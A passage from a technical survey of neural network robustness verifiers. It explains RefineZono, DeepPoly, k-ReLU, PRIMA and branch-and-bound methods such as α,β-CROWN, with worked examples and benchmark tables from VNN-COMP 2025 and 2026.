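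The complete method of Tjeng and colleagues is too slow for the 9×200 network. Interval bounds are too loose to be useful at this depth, and computing the neuron bounds with linear programs takes over 20 minutes per image before the main MILP starts. On some images that RefineZono certified in about 14 minutes, their method had not finished after several days.

As with Tjeng and colleagues' method, larger networks do not always take longer to verify. ConvBig has about ten times as many neurons as ConvSmall and was tested with a larger ε, but it took 193 seconds while ConvSmall took 748 with the same solver settings. ConvBig was faster because DiffAI had trained it to be easy to certify, and ConvSmall had no such training. The training left few neurons that could become positive in the layers RefineZono refines, and those few were easier for the solver. The three longest times in the table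 are all for networks without robust training.

To test the rule for choosing neurons, Singh and colleagues reversed it on the 9×200 network, so that the neurons it ranked last got the full time limit. The running time barely changed, and RefineZono no longer certified two images that it had certified before. This is weak evidence for the rule, since two images are about 2% of the sample. The test is also mild, because every candidate neuron still gets some solver time after the reversal.

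### A larger retest

The first comparison used at most 100 images per network. Later the same year, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues repeated it in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* on the first 1,000 images, with nine networks and in some cases a larger ε. RefineZono's lead over DeepPoly shrank on the 9×200 network. Of the 950 correctly classified images, RefineZono certified 316 (33%), in 860 seconds each, and DeepPoly certified 259 (27%). On the 6×100 network, at the larger ε of 0.026, RefineZono certified 312 images and DeepPoly 160.

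On the networks trained for robustness, RefineZono had no advantage at all:

| Network | ε | Correctly classified | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 929 | 711, 21 s | 648, 285 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 630 | 359, 4 s | 347, 716 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2/255 | 631 | 421, 43 s | 305, 592 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 290 | 243, 12 s | 243, 27 s |

This is probably because RefineZono uses DeepZ for the convolutional layers, where its bounds are often looser than DeepPoly's, and refining the last few layers cannot make up for all of that looseness. The original paper had already suggested applying the same refinement to DeepPoly, whose ReLU rule also depends on l and u.

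### Using the solver more selectively

When RefineZono bounds a neuron in an early layer, it gives a binary variable to every unstable ReLU before that neuron. The method in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) encodes only a few of those ReLUs exactly and uses triangles for the rest. This makes it practical to run the solver on every neuron in all but the first hidden layer of a fully connected network. The method uses 48 binary variables per problem for the second hidden layer, at least 21 for the third, and only a handful for the deepest.

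The choice of those few ReLUs matters. An earlier method scored each one by the width of its interval times the size of its outgoing weight, the same two quantities that RefineZono uses to rank neurons. This score can be high even when encoding the ReLU exactly would not change the result. For example, if the solver is maximising a neuron's value and a ReLU feeds into it with a negative weight, the solver makes the ReLU's output as small as the triangle allows, which is already the correct value, max(0, x).

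Liao and colleagues therefore solve the linear program first and look at its solution. For a ReLU in the layer just before the target, the score is

weight × (output in the LP solution − correct output for the same input)

The score also extends to ReLUs one layer further back. It is provably at least as large as the improvement from encoding that ReLU alone exactly, so encoding a ReLU with a score of zero brings no improvement by itself. On one CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 neurons, four binary variables chosen by this score gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by width and weight.

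Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, first gives each image a few seconds with α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on case-splitting, and uses the solver on whatever is left. They tested it on ERAN's 9×200 network, which they call 8×200 because it has eight hidden layers, with the first 100 images and the same ε of 0.015:

| Verifier | Images certified, of 100 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| RefineZono (2019) | about 37 | 826 s |
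| α,β-CROWN, limit of 2,000 s | 37 | 1,083 s |
| Refined β-CROWN | 75 | 83 s |
| Hybrid MILP | 83 | 78 s |

Attacks found counterexamples for six of the 97 correctly classified images, so no sound verifier could certify more than 91. The times are not directly comparable, since Liao and colleagues used a newer machine with 32 processor cores and two graphics cards. But hardware alone cannot explain the results, because α,β-CROWN ran on the same machine and certified no more images than RefineZono had in 2019. Refined β-CROWN also uses MILP to compute accurate bounds for the early neurons before it splits cases.

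Liao and colleagues also found, on a smaller MNIST network, that the bounds in the third layer were much tighter when they computed the second layer's bounds with partial MILP instead of linear programs. This supports RefineZono's approach of using its most precise method in the early layers, where the problems are still small.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) instead tightens the bounds of any layer with algorithms that run on graphics cards, so it needs no external solver.

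## DeepPoly and RefinePoly: polyhedral bounds and joint treatment of neurons

RefineZono runs a solver to correct errors that DeepZ's parallelogram causes. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which avoids many of these errors without a solver by using a different shape.

### Two lines and an interval

DeepPoly stores three things for each neuron:

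- a linear lower bound, written in terms of earlier neurons
- a linear upper bound, also in terms of earlier neurons
- an interval [l, u]

For a weighted sum, both linear bounds equal the sum itself, so nothing is lost. For an unstable ReLU, y = max(0, x), the upper bound is the top edge of the triangle from the section on exact solvers:

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The triangle also has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. DeepPoly keeps the one that gives the smaller area, which is y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise.

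Keeping both edges would be more precise, but the number of bounds would grow exponentially. If a neuron adds up 30 ReLU outputs, there is only one way to combine their lower bounds when each has one, but there are 2³⁰ ways, over a billion, when each has two.

DeepPoly computes the intervals by back-substitution. To find a neuron's lower bound, it starts with the neuron's formula and replaces each earlier neuron with its linear lower bound if its coefficient is positive, or its linear upper bound if its coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain, then inserts the input intervals. The work for one neuron grows with the number of layers and the square of the layer width. Stopping the substitution early and using the stored intervals at that layer saves time but usually gives looser bounds.

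### The example network without a solver

On the two-input network where DeepZ failed, DeepPoly proceeds as follows:

1. x₃ = x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so x₅ = x₃. x₄ = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 0.5.
2. In x₇ = x₅ − x₆ + 1, the neuron x₆ has a negative coefficient, so DeepPoly inserts its upper bound. This gives x₇ ≥ x₃ − 0.5x₄ + 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
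3. x₇ is positive, so x₉ = x₇. x₈ = x₇ − 2 ranges from −1.5 to 1, so DeepPoly keeps the lower bound x₁₀ ≥ 0.
4. The margin is x₉ + 2x₁₀ + 0.25, which is at least 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75.

The margin is positive, which proves the property. DeepZ's lower bound was −0.45, the interval bound was 0.25 and the true minimum is 1.25. Separate bounds on the two outputs, x₁₁ ≥ 2.25 and x₁₂ ≤ 4, would not have proved the property.

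On the small network from the first section, DeepPoly finds the exact minimum margin of 6, while DeepZ gave a lower bound of 5. DeepPoly keeps the constraint z₄ ≥ 0, so the margin 3z₃ + z₄ is at least 3z₃ = 12x₁ − 6x₂, whose minimum is 6.

### DeepPoly's shape and DeepZ's

For a ReLU, the two shapes have the same top edge, and both lower edges pass through the origin. The shapes differ only in the slope of the lower edge, which is u/(u − l) for DeepZ and either 0 or 1 for DeepPoly. DeepPoly's area is ½(u − l) · min(u, −l), which is never more than DeepZ's area of −ul and equals it when l = −u.

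However, neither shape contains the other, so the smaller area does not guarantee a tighter result. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and y = max(0, x):

| Quantity | DeepPoly's lower bound | DeepZ's lower bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| y − 0.5x | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

DeepZ's bound on y is loose because its parallelogram allows negative outputs. DeepPoly loses precision on y − 0.5x because its lower edge stays at zero for positive x, where y increases.

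DeepPoly is usually more precise than DeepZ on trained networks, though there are a few exceptions, such as MNIST ConvBig at ε = 0.2, where DeepZ was slightly ahead. On the CIFAR-10 version of ConvBig at ε = 0.008, ETH Zurich reports verification rates of 40% for DeepPoly and 33% for DeepZ, but DeepPoly took 331 seconds per image, compared with 46 for DeepZ.

DeepPoly's advantage is smaller for sigmoid and tanh. If a neuron's input range lies entirely on one side of zero, one of DeepPoly's two bounding lines joins the endpoints of the curve over that range, which makes the bounds tighter than DeepZ's parallel band. If the range includes both negative and positive values, DeepPoly gives exactly the same band as DeepZ.

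The DeepPoly paper also proved robustness to rotation with interpolated pixels, which its authors believed to be the first such proof. A single shape for the whole range of angles was too imprecise, so they divided the range into small pieces and ran DeepPoly on each.

### CROWN's bound

CROWN, a verifier published in 2018, computes equally precise bounds but derives them differently. It treats verification as minimising the margin, replaces each activation function with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, and works backwards from the output. For ReLU networks, this is the same calculation as DeepPoly's back-substitution.

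*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a single backward pass that covers several of these verifiers. The user supplies a slope α between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU, and the pass uses y ≥ αx as its lower bound. It reproduces Fast-Lin, which is as precise as DeepZ, when α = u/(u − l), and it reproduces CROWN when the slopes are chosen by CROWN's rule. Any α in this range is sound because αx never exceeds max(0, x). Later variants of CROWN use this freedom to optimise the slopes.

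### The limit of one neuron at a time

No choice of slopes can give tighter bounds than the full triangle, the smallest convex shape around the graph of a single ReLU. Salman and colleagues studied how much precision a verifier could gain by using the triangle for every ReLU. They solved linear programs for each neuron to get the tightest bounds the triangles allow, then solved another set for the margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years.

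The gain over a much faster method was small. The distances at which attacks changed the label were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the distances the linear programs could certify. Some of that gap may come from weak attacks, but the researchers found a similar gap where they had exact answers from MILP. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that it applies to a family of dual methods that look quite different.

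An example from the k-ReLU paper, *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, shows the cause with two neurons. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the task is to prove that x₇ is at most 4:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄)
- x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆

Both x₃ and x₄ range from −2 to 2, so the triangles give x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1. Substituting these bounds gives x₇ ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3, and this upper bound reaches 5 at the input (1, −1). At that input x₇ is actually 4, which is its maximum over all inputs. There x₃ and x₅ are both 0, but the triangle allows x₅ = 1.

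The triangle for x₅ must allow this because it depends only on x₃, so it doesn't capture the constraint that x₃ must be 0 whenever x₄ is 2. The possible pairs (x₃, x₄) form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), but the two separate intervals describe the whole square around it. Solving a linear program with all the triangle constraints still gives 5.

### k-ReLU: one shape for several neurons

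The k-ReLU method bounds a group of k unstable neurons together. For the two neurons above, it cuts the diamond into four parts according to the signs of x₃ and x₄. Within each part both ReLUs are linear, so their outputs are known exactly. The method then computes the convex hull of the four results, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The hull satisfies an inequality that links the two neurons:

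2x₅ + 2x₆ ≤ x₃ + x₄ + 2

Checking the corners of the four parts is enough to confirm the inequality, because a linear inequality that holds at the corners of a shape holds throughout it. At (2, 0) the outputs are 2 and 0, and both sides equal 4. At (−2, 0) both outputs are 0, and both sides equal 0. The corners (0, 2) and (0, −2) work the same way, and at the centre the inequality is 0 ≤ 2.

Since x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, the inequality implies that x₅ + x₆ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. Because x₆ ≤ 2 as well, x₇ = (x₅ + x₆) + x₆ ≤ 4, which proves the property.

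In a real network, the exact set of inputs to a group is too complicated to compute. Singh and colleagues enclose it by bounding every sum of the group's inputs in which each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. DeepPoly's back-substitution computes these bounds. This gives eight inequalities for two neurons, enough to describe the diamond exactly, and 26 for three. The resulting shape is called an octahedron, even when it has more than eight faces.

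kPoly, the verifier built on this idea, runs DeepPoly first. If DeepPoly fails, kPoly gives the joint inequalities to an LP solver together with the triangles. On the fully connected networks it also uses the solver to tighten the intervals of individual neurons, as RefineZono does.

The effect builds up over the layers. Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box around the ten outputs of the 9×200 network at ε = 0.015. It was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with single neurons, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. The volume is a product of ten ranges, so each output's range was on average about eight times narrower with groups of three than with single neurons.

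Of the first 100 MNIST images, kPoly certified 20 on ConvSmall when it treated neurons individually and 35 when it treated them in groups. kPoly groups the neurons with the largest triangles together, but this choice mattered little, since it certified 34 images with random groups.

### PRIMA: many overlapping groups

Exact convex hulls are expensive, so kPoly could use only a few groups, most of them without neurons in common. PRIMA, by Müller and colleagues, replaces the exact hull with a fast approximation and can therefore use many more. It processes each layer in four steps:

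1. Choose overlapping groups of neurons, usually three per group, with at most one neuron shared by any two groups.
2. Enclose each group's inputs in an octahedron, as kPoly does.
3. Split the octahedron by sign, apply the exact ReLU in each part, and rejoin the parts in an approximate convex hull.
4. Collect the inequalities from all the groups.

A final linear program combines these inequalities with the constraints for the rest of the network and minimises each margin.

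In step 3, PRIMA adds one output at a time. For the diamond, it first joins the parts that differ in the sign of x₄, in three dimensions (x₃, x₄ and x₆), and then adds x₅. The approximation is exact in up to three dimensions and loses precision slowly beyond that.

The approximate hull must contain every reachable point. PRIMA ensures this by working in a dual space, which swaps a shape's corners and faces. Joining two shapes then means finding the overlap of their duals. The algorithm may miss some corners of this overlap, but each missed corner only leaves out an inequality in the original space, so the final shape can be too large but never too small.

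For a group of four ReLUs, this reduced the time from several minutes to less than 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues found that the best use of this speed was to add more small groups rather than enlarge them. The exact grouping again mattered only moderately. Random groups improved the margin bounds by about 10% less, and using twice as many made up the difference.

PRIMA also handles sigmoid and tanh, for which exact hulls are impractical. On a tanh network with nine layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.006, DeepPoly certified 18 of 98 correctly classified images and PRIMA certified 52. The average time rose from 0.4 to 186 seconds.

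### What each refinement contributes

Müller and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on the 6×100 MNIST network, using the first 100 images and ε = 0.026. The network classified 99 of them correctly. Counterexamples were known for nine of those, so no sound verifier could certify more than 90.

| Method | Images certified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles only | 21 | 3 s |
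| Triangles, with neuron bounds tightened by LP | 27 | 24 s |
| Joint constraints | 28 | 17 s |
| Joint constraints and LP-tightened bounds | 45 | 99 s |
| The same, with MILP bounds in the second layer | 54 | 115 s |
| The same, with an exact encoding of up to 100 neurons in the last two layers | 60 | 189 s |

Joint constraints alone added seven images and tighter neuron bounds alone added six, but together they added 24. The two methods work better together because the joint constraints depend on the shape that encloses each group's inputs, and tighter neuron bounds shrink that shape.

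### RefinePoly's results

ETH Zurich uses the name RefinePoly for the combination of DeepPoly, refinement with MILP or LP, and PRIMA's joint constraints. The name is older than PRIMA. Müller and colleagues plot RefinePoly, kPoly and PRIMA as separate verifiers, so an older result labelled "RefinePoly" may not include joint constraints. For convolutional networks, the current version replaces DeepPoly with GPUPoly, an implementation for graphics cards.

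The next table combines ETH Zurich's results for RefinePoly with the earlier ones for DeepPoly and kPoly. The counts are out of the first 1,000 test images, except for CNN-A and CNN-B, where they are out of 100 correctly classified images. The upper bound is the number of correctly classified images for which no attack found a counterexample.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | kPoly | RefinePoly | Upper bound | RefinePoly's mean time |
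|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 160 | 441 | 510 | 842 | 159 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 182 | 369 | 428 | 820 | 301 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 292 | 574 | 690 | 901 | 224 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 259 | 506 | 624 | 911 | 395 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 158 | 347 | 598 | 746 | 42 s |
| MNIST ConvBig (robustly trained) | 0.3 | 711 | 736 | 775 | 804 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall (robustly trained) | 2/255 | 359 | 399 | 446 | 482 | 13 s |
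| CIFAR-10 ConvBig (robustly trained) | 2/255 | 421 | 459 | 483 | 613 | 176 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet (robustly trained) | 8/255 | 243 | 245 | 249 | 253 | 64 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A (partly robust training) | 2/255 | – | – | 50 | 69 | 21 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B (robustly trained) | 2/255 | – | – | 43 | 83 | 260 s |

RefinePoly certified more than twice as many images as DeepPoly on all five networks without robust training. It still left many undecided, including 287 on the 9×200 network, 332 on the 6×100 network and 40 of the 83 candidates on CNN-B. These images may or may not be robust, since there is neither a proof nor a known counterexample for any of them.

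On the 9×200 network, much of the gap came from the verifier. At the same ε, Liao and colleagues' later Hybrid MILP certified 83 of the first 100 images, whereas RefinePoly certified about two thirds of the correctly classified images in the larger sample. On the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network, a large part of the gap came from the attacks. The PRIMA paper gives an upper bound of 550 for this network instead of 613, with almost the same number of certified images (482). So about half of the 130 undecided images in ETH Zurich's table seem to be fragile.

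The ResNet's gap of four images is due mostly to the network's training, not to the verifier. The network has over 100,000 neurons, but according to Müller and colleagues, training regularised it so heavily that even an exact MILP check is feasible. It classifies only 289 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its certified accuracy is about 25%. On CNN-B, which has about 17,000 neurons and was trained using attacks rather than a certification method, RefinePoly certified barely half of the images that might be robust and took four times as long per image.

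### What larger groups can and cannot do

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that a verifier would not always get exact bounds even if it had unlimited computing power and treated all the neurons in a layer as one group. They formalised their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

Their example has two hidden neurons, u₁ and u₂, and outputs |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. For the chosen inputs, the possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments from it to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The output is at least 1 everywhere on this set. But a convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. A verifier that passes a convex shape from one layer to the next therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling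 up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem in general. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole network, Mao and colleagues add layers that leave the values unchanged until no block of that size covers both halves of the example. They call the result a universal convex barrier because it applies to groups of neurons as well as single ones. It is a worst-case result and does not measure the error on trained networks.

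Joint relaxations can still give exact bounds for some functions where single-neuron relaxations cannot. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied which functions have a ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Joint relaxations need only a single layer to bound every continuous piecewise linear function of one input exactly. Single-neuron relaxations cannot exactly bound any ReLU network for max(x₁, x₂), which has only two inputs. Mao and colleagues show that every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs, has some network that a joint relaxation of whole layers bounds exactly. Their construction uses the exact bounds, so it does not help find them.

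The maximum of two numbers also shows a weakness of k-ReLU. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes this maximum. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, its largest output is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. k-ReLU gives the same bound because it groups only unstable neurons, and this network has just one. A relaxation that also includes the stable neuron carrying x₂ obtains ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact bound of 1.

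The network on which DeepPoly found a margin of 0.75 has the same weakness. Each of its hidden layers has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU cannot improve the result. Linking x₆ to the stable neuron x₃ as well as to x₄ gives x₆ ≤ (x₃ + x₄)/2 = x₁. Then x₇ is at least x₂ + 1, and the bound on the margin rises to 1.25, which is the margin's true minimum.

Mao and colleagues also considered verifiers that split a problem into cases and bound each one separately. A verifier that relaxes whole layers jointly never needs more cases under the worst splitting order than one that relaxes neurons individually, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer than one using DeepPoly. However, each case takes longer to bound, and Mao and colleagues left practical algorithms to future work.

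## Branch and bound: splitting the problem into cases

PRIMA and k-ReLU tighten the bounds for the whole input set at once. Branch and bound starts with bounds that are faster to compute and, if those fail, splits the problem into cases that are easier to bound. Verifiers based on this method now outperform the ERAN tools. Liao and colleagues quote earlier results for CNN-B, the CIFAR-10 network on which RefinePoly left many images undecided. In those results, PRIMA certified 38% of the test images in 344 seconds each, while β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, certified 46.5% in 32 seconds each.

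Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin with a fast method such as DeepPoly. At first there is only one case, the whole problem.
2. If the bound is positive, the property holds in this case, and the verifier moves on to the next.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and replace the case with two new ones. The neuron's input is at least zero in one and negative in the other.
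4. Repeat until no cases remain, which proves the property, or until a counterexample appears.

In each new case the chosen ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation, so the bounds usually become tighter. The two cases together cover every input, so proving the property in both proves it for the original problem. Many tools run an attack first, because finding a counterexample ends the search.

The k-ReLU example from the previous section shows the effect. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the task is to prove that x₇ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 4. The triangle relaxation gives only 5. Splitting on the first ReLU, and keeping the triangle's bound 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 for the second, gives:

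- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then x₇ ≤ 2x₁ + 2 ≤ 4.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then x₇ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 2 ≤ 4.

One split proves the property without a joint inequality. Splitting on the second ReLU instead would leave a case whose bound is still 5, so the verifier would have to split again. Verifiers therefore score the unstable neurons before each split, using the weights and current bounds to estimate how much splitting on each would improve the result.

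### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also split the range of an input in two. In the small network from the first section, interval arithmetic could not prove y₁ ≥ 1.5 because its lower bound was 1. Splitting the range of x₂ at 0.5 raises the bound to 2.5 in the lower half and 1.5 in the upper half, which proves the property. Splitting the range of x₁ would not help, because the lower half would still have a bound of 1.

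Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, as RefineZono's ACAS Xu test showed. Halving every input range gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split on neurons.

### How α,β-CROWN bounds each case

α,β-CROWN, developed by researchers at several American universities and RWTH Aachen in Germany, extends CROWN's backward pass with two sets of adjustable numbers. The first set, α, contains the slopes of the lower lines y ≥ αx. In the previous section's comparison of DeepPoly with DeepZ, a slope of 0 gave the exact bound on y, while a slope of 0.5 gave the exact bound on y − 0.5x.

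Because the best slope depends on the quantity being bounded, α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, raising the bound in small steps. It does this for the hidden layers as well as the output. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time.

The second set, β, accounts for the splits. In the small network, one case has x₁ − 3x₂ ≥ 0 and a margin of 13x₁ − 9x₂. A backward pass that ignores the condition takes the minimum over the whole input box, which is 4, at (1, 1). That input does not belong to this case. To take the condition into account, the verifier subtracts β(x₁ − 3x₂), where the multiplier β is zero or more. The subtracted term is never negative within the case, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

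margin ≥ (13 − β)x₁ + (3β − 9)x₂

For β between 0 and 3, the minimum over the box is 4 + 2β. At β = 3 it reaches 10, the exact minimum for this case, and larger values of β lower it. In a deeper network, each split neuron has its own multiplier, and the verifier tunes the multipliers together with the slopes.

A linear program could also use the split conditions, but α,β-CROWN's calculations are mostly matrix operations that graphics processors can perform for many cases at once. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with batches of 512 or 1,024 cases.

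### Cutting planes and other additions

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that excludes some of the false solutions a relaxation allows, but no real ones. The joint inequalities of k-ReLU have this effect. GCP-CROWN, an extension of β-CROWN, adds cutting planes to the backward pass. This raised the share of certified images on CNN-B from 46.5% to 48.5%, while the mean time rose from 32 to 58 seconds.

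A newer extension, BICCOS, derives cutting planes from cases the verifier has already proved. Suppose a case fixes ten neurons, but the proof still holds when only two of them, p and q, are fixed as active. Then no counterexample anywhere in the problem can have both p and q active. In the binary variables of the MILP encoding, this is the inequality a_p + a_q ≤ 1, which can tighten the bounds of other cases.

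Clip-and-Verify removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. The developers report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it more than halved both the problem size and the total running time on networks that serve as stability proofs for controllers. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a MILP solver.

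### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and an undecided query earns nothing. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark (a set of related queries) so that the best tool scores 100.

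The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible scores were 1,600 and 2,400. The 2026 figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Tool | Main approach | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds, branch and bound | – | 2,278.6 |
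| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Linear bounds, conflict learning | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, input and neuron splitting | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | – | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | Star sets and zonotopes | – | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | – | 665.3 |
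| ACT | Abstract bounds, branch and bound | – | 650.3 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 593.3 | 450.8 |
| Agate | Intervals, input splitting | – | 0 |

None of the entrants was an ERAN tool, although MN-BaB, which builds on ERAN and PRIMA, came second in 2022. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. NeuralSAT would have finished just ahead of PyRAT in 2026 if it had not lost points for incorrect results.

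The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries, of which α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%). It had the highest score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. The next table gives the number of queries that four of the tools solved, by proof or counterexample, on a selection of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
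| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 823 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 100 s | 150 | 150 | 148 | 146 | 149 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 35 |
| Challenging certified training | – | 6 min on average | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 11 |
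| VGG16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | – |

SuperSimple is a useful baseline because it runs an attack and computes bounds with tuned slopes, but never splits. It solved 46% of all queries in the main track, including nearly all those on malware classifiers. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it found counterexamples but proved no properties, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139. The comparison exaggerates the value of splitting, because the proposers of these two benchmarks had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

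The VGG16 result shows that branch and bound can prove some properties of a very large network, but the queries vary greatly in difficulty, from those that allow a single pixel to change to those that allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

The certified-training benchmark was designed to be hard. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six networks trained for certified robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries timed out, and the proposer chose 18 of the 60 competition queries from these. The 38 solved queries are therefore weak evidence of the share of ordinary images that α,β-CROWN can decide on these networks.

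### Where the zonotope tools stand

PyRAT came third in both years. Like DeepZ, it encloses the reachable values in zonotopes, but it splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It splits the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ReLU networks, where it also uses a graphics processor.

On ACAS Xu, PyRAT solved as many queries as α,β-CROWN. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries, which appear to check property 1 on the 45 networks. Reluplex had needed about 110 hours in total for 41 of them.

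PyRAT falls behind on larger image classifiers. On TinyImageNet, it proved 75 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. It also solved only 8 of 80 queries about the stability of a drone controller, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80. These results do not isolate the effect of the zonotopes, since the tools also differ in how they choose splits and how efficiently they use the hardware.

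Zonotopes may have an advantage when a property relates several networks or inputs, because shared noise symbols can represent the links between them. PyRAT's developers say that zonotopes with shared symbols enable it to support the new properties in VNN-LIB 2.0. On "isomorphic ACAS Xu", a benchmark available only in that format, PyRAT solved 40 of 50 queries, α,β-CROWN solved all 50, and Vibecheck solved 38.

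### Exponential growth

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because it can keep splitting until only linear programs remain. In the worst case, it must solve 2ᵏ linear programs for k unstable neurons. It avoids most of them only if the bounds become positive after a few splits.

The competition includes a benchmark built from the same kind of 3-SAT formulas as the hardness proof for Reluplex. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 queries. The formulas are random and have at most 100 variables, which is easy for a modern SAT solver, so this result does not contradict the worst-case hardness.

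Another benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. Its developers report that properties become harder to verify after this rewrite, so difficulty depends on how the network represents the function as well as on the function itself.

When the bounds improve slowly, extra time helps very little. Raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds allows a verifier to examine about 200 times as many cases. If it has to split every case, that is enough for only seven or eight more neurons on each path, since each additional neuron doubles the number of cases. Liao and colleagues measured the effect on the first 100 images for several networks that nobody had trained to be easy to verify. The table shows the percentage of images left undecided:

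| Network | ReLU neurons | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Hybrid MILP | Hybrid MILP's mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 57% | 50% | 13% | 46 s |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 50% | 46% | 8% | 71 s |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 63% | 58% | 15% | 61 s |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 56% | 54% | 8% | 78 s |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 53% | 50% | 10% | 402 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 16,634 | 28% | 20% | 11% | 417 s |

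### Hybrid MILP

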